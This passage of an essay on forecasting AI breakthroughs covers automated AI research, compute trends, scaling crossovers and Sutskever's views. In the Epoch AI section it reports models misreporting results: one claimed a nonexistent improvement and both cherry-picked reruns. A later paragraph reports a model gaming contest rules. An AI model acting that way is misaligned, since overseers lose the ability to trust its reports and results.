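Today's systems use language models to propose the changes, which lets them draw on the whole published literature. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this shows competence but is little evidence of an ability to find a breakthrough. doubleAI's *Can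 LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reports an AI agent that goes further by changing a network's design, data or learning rule while the network is still training.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether models can find something new. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the technique to invent one just as good. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

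OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, and it seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no improvement, though it claimed one in its write-up. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the better results. Selecting results this way can show a gain when there is none, because the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For the CIFAR-10 networks that Cireşan's group measured in 2011, that would be about 0.3 percentage points.

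The follow-up tests are more informative about combinations. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and both remembered details of it. Astra rebuilt part of the technique and got the highest score, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Gwern attributes the same mistake, abandoning a good method because early trials went badly, to the whole field before 2012. Fable 5 also fell short of the original, even though Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Knowing the right idea was therefore not enough. Similarly, Hinton's group had most of AlexNet's parts in July 2012 but still needed months of adjustment.

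This was a test of one technique, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. AI systems have been more successful at tasks with a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on a single GPU. Fable 5 reached the state of the art, but it also excelled at exploiting loopholes in the rules. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models at a similar task, speeding up the training of a small language model. Some attempts ran for eight days. The company is not confident that the resulting methods would work at larger scale.

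According to the *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026, AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Right technology, wrong date

Even a correct forecast of what will work may be of little use without a date. Gwern argues this in *Timing Technology*, starting from a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab. He finds that the lab's researchers foresaw much of the digital life of the 1990s and 2000s, but few of them made fortunes from it, while others who arrived at the right moment did.

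His other examples follow the same pattern. In 1989 General Magic imagined a world of small, networked touchscreen devices, which Apple and Google made a success nearly two decades later. Investors in the online shop Pets.com were right that Americans would buy pet food over the internet, but they lost their whole investment. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, long before computers or screens were good enough. Palmer Luckey, whose headset company Facebook bought in 2014, has said that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention. If he is right, virtual reality had a hardware overhang too.

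Gwern argues that a product depends on several bottlenecks, and an error about any one of them can put the predicted date off by years. Good ideas attract optimists, so somebody always tries too early, and anyone who waits for certainty loses to a competitor. He concludes that forecasts are nearly useless to an individual but valuable to society, which can back many attempts.

He compares the best policy to Thompson sampling, a rule for choosing between gambles with unknown odds. A player facing several slot machines guesses a plausible payout for each, based on what it has paid so far, and plays the one with the highest guess. The guesses for a machine with few plays vary widely, so even one that looks unpromising gets an occasional try. In research, this means still spending a little money on neglected ideas and retrying failed ones when conditions change.

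The argument would be stronger if Gwern had counted every forecast in the book, including those that never came true. Forecasts without dates also can't be proven wrong, because they may still come true. His evidence comes mainly from companies, which often go bankrupt when they are too early. Being early is less of a problem for researchers. Fukushima published his network 33 years before AlexNet, and others could still use his idea when they needed it.

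Trends in hardware are a more promising basis for dates, because computing power grows fairly steadily. Moravec's forecast from 1998 came within a year or two of the computing power that AlexNet used. The accuracy of such a date depends on the growth rate:

error in years = ln(error in the estimated compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. The table compares this with the earlier rate of growth from better chips alone.

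| Error in the estimated compute | Doubling every two years | 4.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 26.6 years | 6.5 years |

Dean's 1990 underestimate, by a factor of more than 10,000, was therefore an error of more than 25 years. Today an underestimate of the same size would be an error of about six and a half years, as long as spending keeps growing fast enough to sustain the trend.

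Even so, the date when a hardware trend predicts a given amount of compute will be available depends on who must be able to afford it. The compute for AlexNet was within reach of a government laboratory in about 1997 and of a graduate student in 2012. The trend also doesn't show which method will use the compute or whether the data will exist. Moravec got the computing power nearly right but expected something other than neural networks to use it.

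### Why small trials mislead

A forecaster might hope to settle the question of method by trying out candidates cheaply. With scale-dependent methods, this can give the wrong answer. The curves that Gundlach's group fitted for the LSTM and the transformer show how. Using those formulas, this is the loss each design should reach at different amounts of training compute (lower is better):

| Training operations | LSTM | Transformer |
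|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 10¹³ | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The group's fits start at 10¹⁶ operations, so the first two rows extend the curves far below the measurements and are only an illustration. But Droppo and Elibol's speech models showed the same reversal, with the LSTM ahead at small sizes. A researcher who tested both designs with 10¹² operations would choose the LSTM.

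The two curves cross where their losses are equal:

C = (86.2 ÷ 39.7)^(1 ÷ (0.093 − 0.067)) ≈ 9 × 10¹² operations

The exponent in this formula is about 38, so small errors in the inputs greatly change the result. If the transformer's starting figure of 86.2 were 10% higher, the crossing would come at 39 times as much compute. With compute growing 4.1 times a year, that is a delay of 2.6 years. Someone who correctly predicted which method would win could easily be wrong about the date by years.

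The best remedy is to test each method at several sizes and compare how fast each improves with size. This takes more compute than a single trial and still leaves a wide margin of error, as the range of Gundlach's estimates for 2023 shows. The sizes need not be close to the largest in use. Krizhevsky needed only two gaming cards, and the base transformer took half a day to train on eight GPUs. Both used far less compute than the largest computers of the time could have supplied.

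The same problem affects the forecasting and search methods above. AutoML-Zero evaluated its programs on tiny tasks, and Wen's system learned from published comparisons, most of them presumably at modest scale. If the next important combination, like AlexNet, has an advantage that grows with scale, both methods would tend to miss it.

### Sudden or smooth?

The history of AlexNet seems to support two opposite expectations about future breakthroughs. One is that they could come with little warning, because the necessary parts may already exist and only need to be combined. The other is that progress will look smooth, because compute grows steadily and brings improvements.

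In a draft on why deep learning came as a surprise, Gwern leans towards the view that progress comes suddenly. He gives the example of Go, where, by his account, people went in about seven months from expecting that programs might beat the world champion in a decade or so to expecting them to be far beyond any human. But he also writes that if researchers had known what they were doing from the start, they would have seen gradual improvement since the 1980s. On this view, the jump in 2012 was the field catching up after years of neglect.

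The strongest argument that progress is smooth comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for grow with compute. The steady improvement in algorithms that other researchers have measured may therefore reflect steady spending on compute rather than a steady supply of discoveries.

Converting a new method's gain into years of ordinary growth makes the two expectations comparable. At 4.1 times a year, a method that cuts the necessary compute by a factor of 10 equals 1.6 years of growth. The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured between AlexNet and 2019 would equal 2.7 years if it came all at once. Because the trend is so steep, a sudden breakthrough today would have to be very large to stand out from it by more than a few years.

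Companies also copy each other quickly. Reasoning models were a new combination that brought a real jump in ability, but rivals soon had their own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 led all others for a little over three months, less than a third as long as GPT-4 had. That was still the second-longest lead of any model up to July 2026.

Whether a breakthrough looks sudden depends mostly on whether anyone has been running the best available method at full scale. Several rich companies do this all the time for language models, so smooth progress seems more likely, although a large enough discovery could still break the trend. A field where the best method is unpopular or nobody has collected the data is more like computer vision in 2011. Progress there is more likely to be sudden and harder to predict from published results.

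### Does AI now need new ideas?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, thinks the leading AI companies are short of ideas. In a November 2025 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that roughly 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

He gave several reasons. Companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew that adding data and compute to the usual recipe would produce a better model. But the text available for pretraining is finite. Computers are also already so large that he doubted another hundredfold increase would transform everything. The most basic problem, in his view, is that AI models generalise much worse than people do.

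Sutskever explains that last point with two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every programming problem they can find. This would explain why models do so well on tests and then make strange mistakes in ordinary work.

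Sutskever also discussed value functions as one possible improvement. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, as a chess player knows that losing a piece is bad without finishing the game. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but he thinks that anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly. It would not solve the problem of generalisation. The Decoder (2025) reports that he said he had ideas about that problem but felt he could not discuss them freely.

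The same article quotes Sutskever's later clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. This claim is much weaker than the phrase "age of research" suggests, and further progress can't refute it.

Sutskever also has an interest in the answer. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Companies such as Google can spend far more on computers, so a company like his has to hope that ideas matter most. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* compares his views with those of the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI and finds that each man's position has shaped his opinions.

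Events since then have partly supported Sutskever. In December 2026, Kaplan credited algorithms, not compute, with most of the recent growth in ability, which suggests that research has mattered more than size. But these algorithms seem to be mainly improvements to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and they have produced rapid progress without the new kind of learning that Sutskever has in mind.

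Anthropic makes a similar distinction about its own research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view, from June 2026, that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. It also reports that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If that is accurate, AI is taking over the step-by-step improvement of known methods, but it is still unclear whether it can also produce the shifts. Epoch AI's test suggests that in autumn 2026 AI could not yet reliably produce even a good new training technique.

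One test of Sutskever's claim is to compare how much practice models and people need to learn a skill that the models' training did not cover. If scaling up the present recipe alone brought models down to about the human amount, he would be wrong. If the gap stayed wide while test scores kept rising, that would be good evidence that a component is missing, but it would not show what the component is or when someone will find it.
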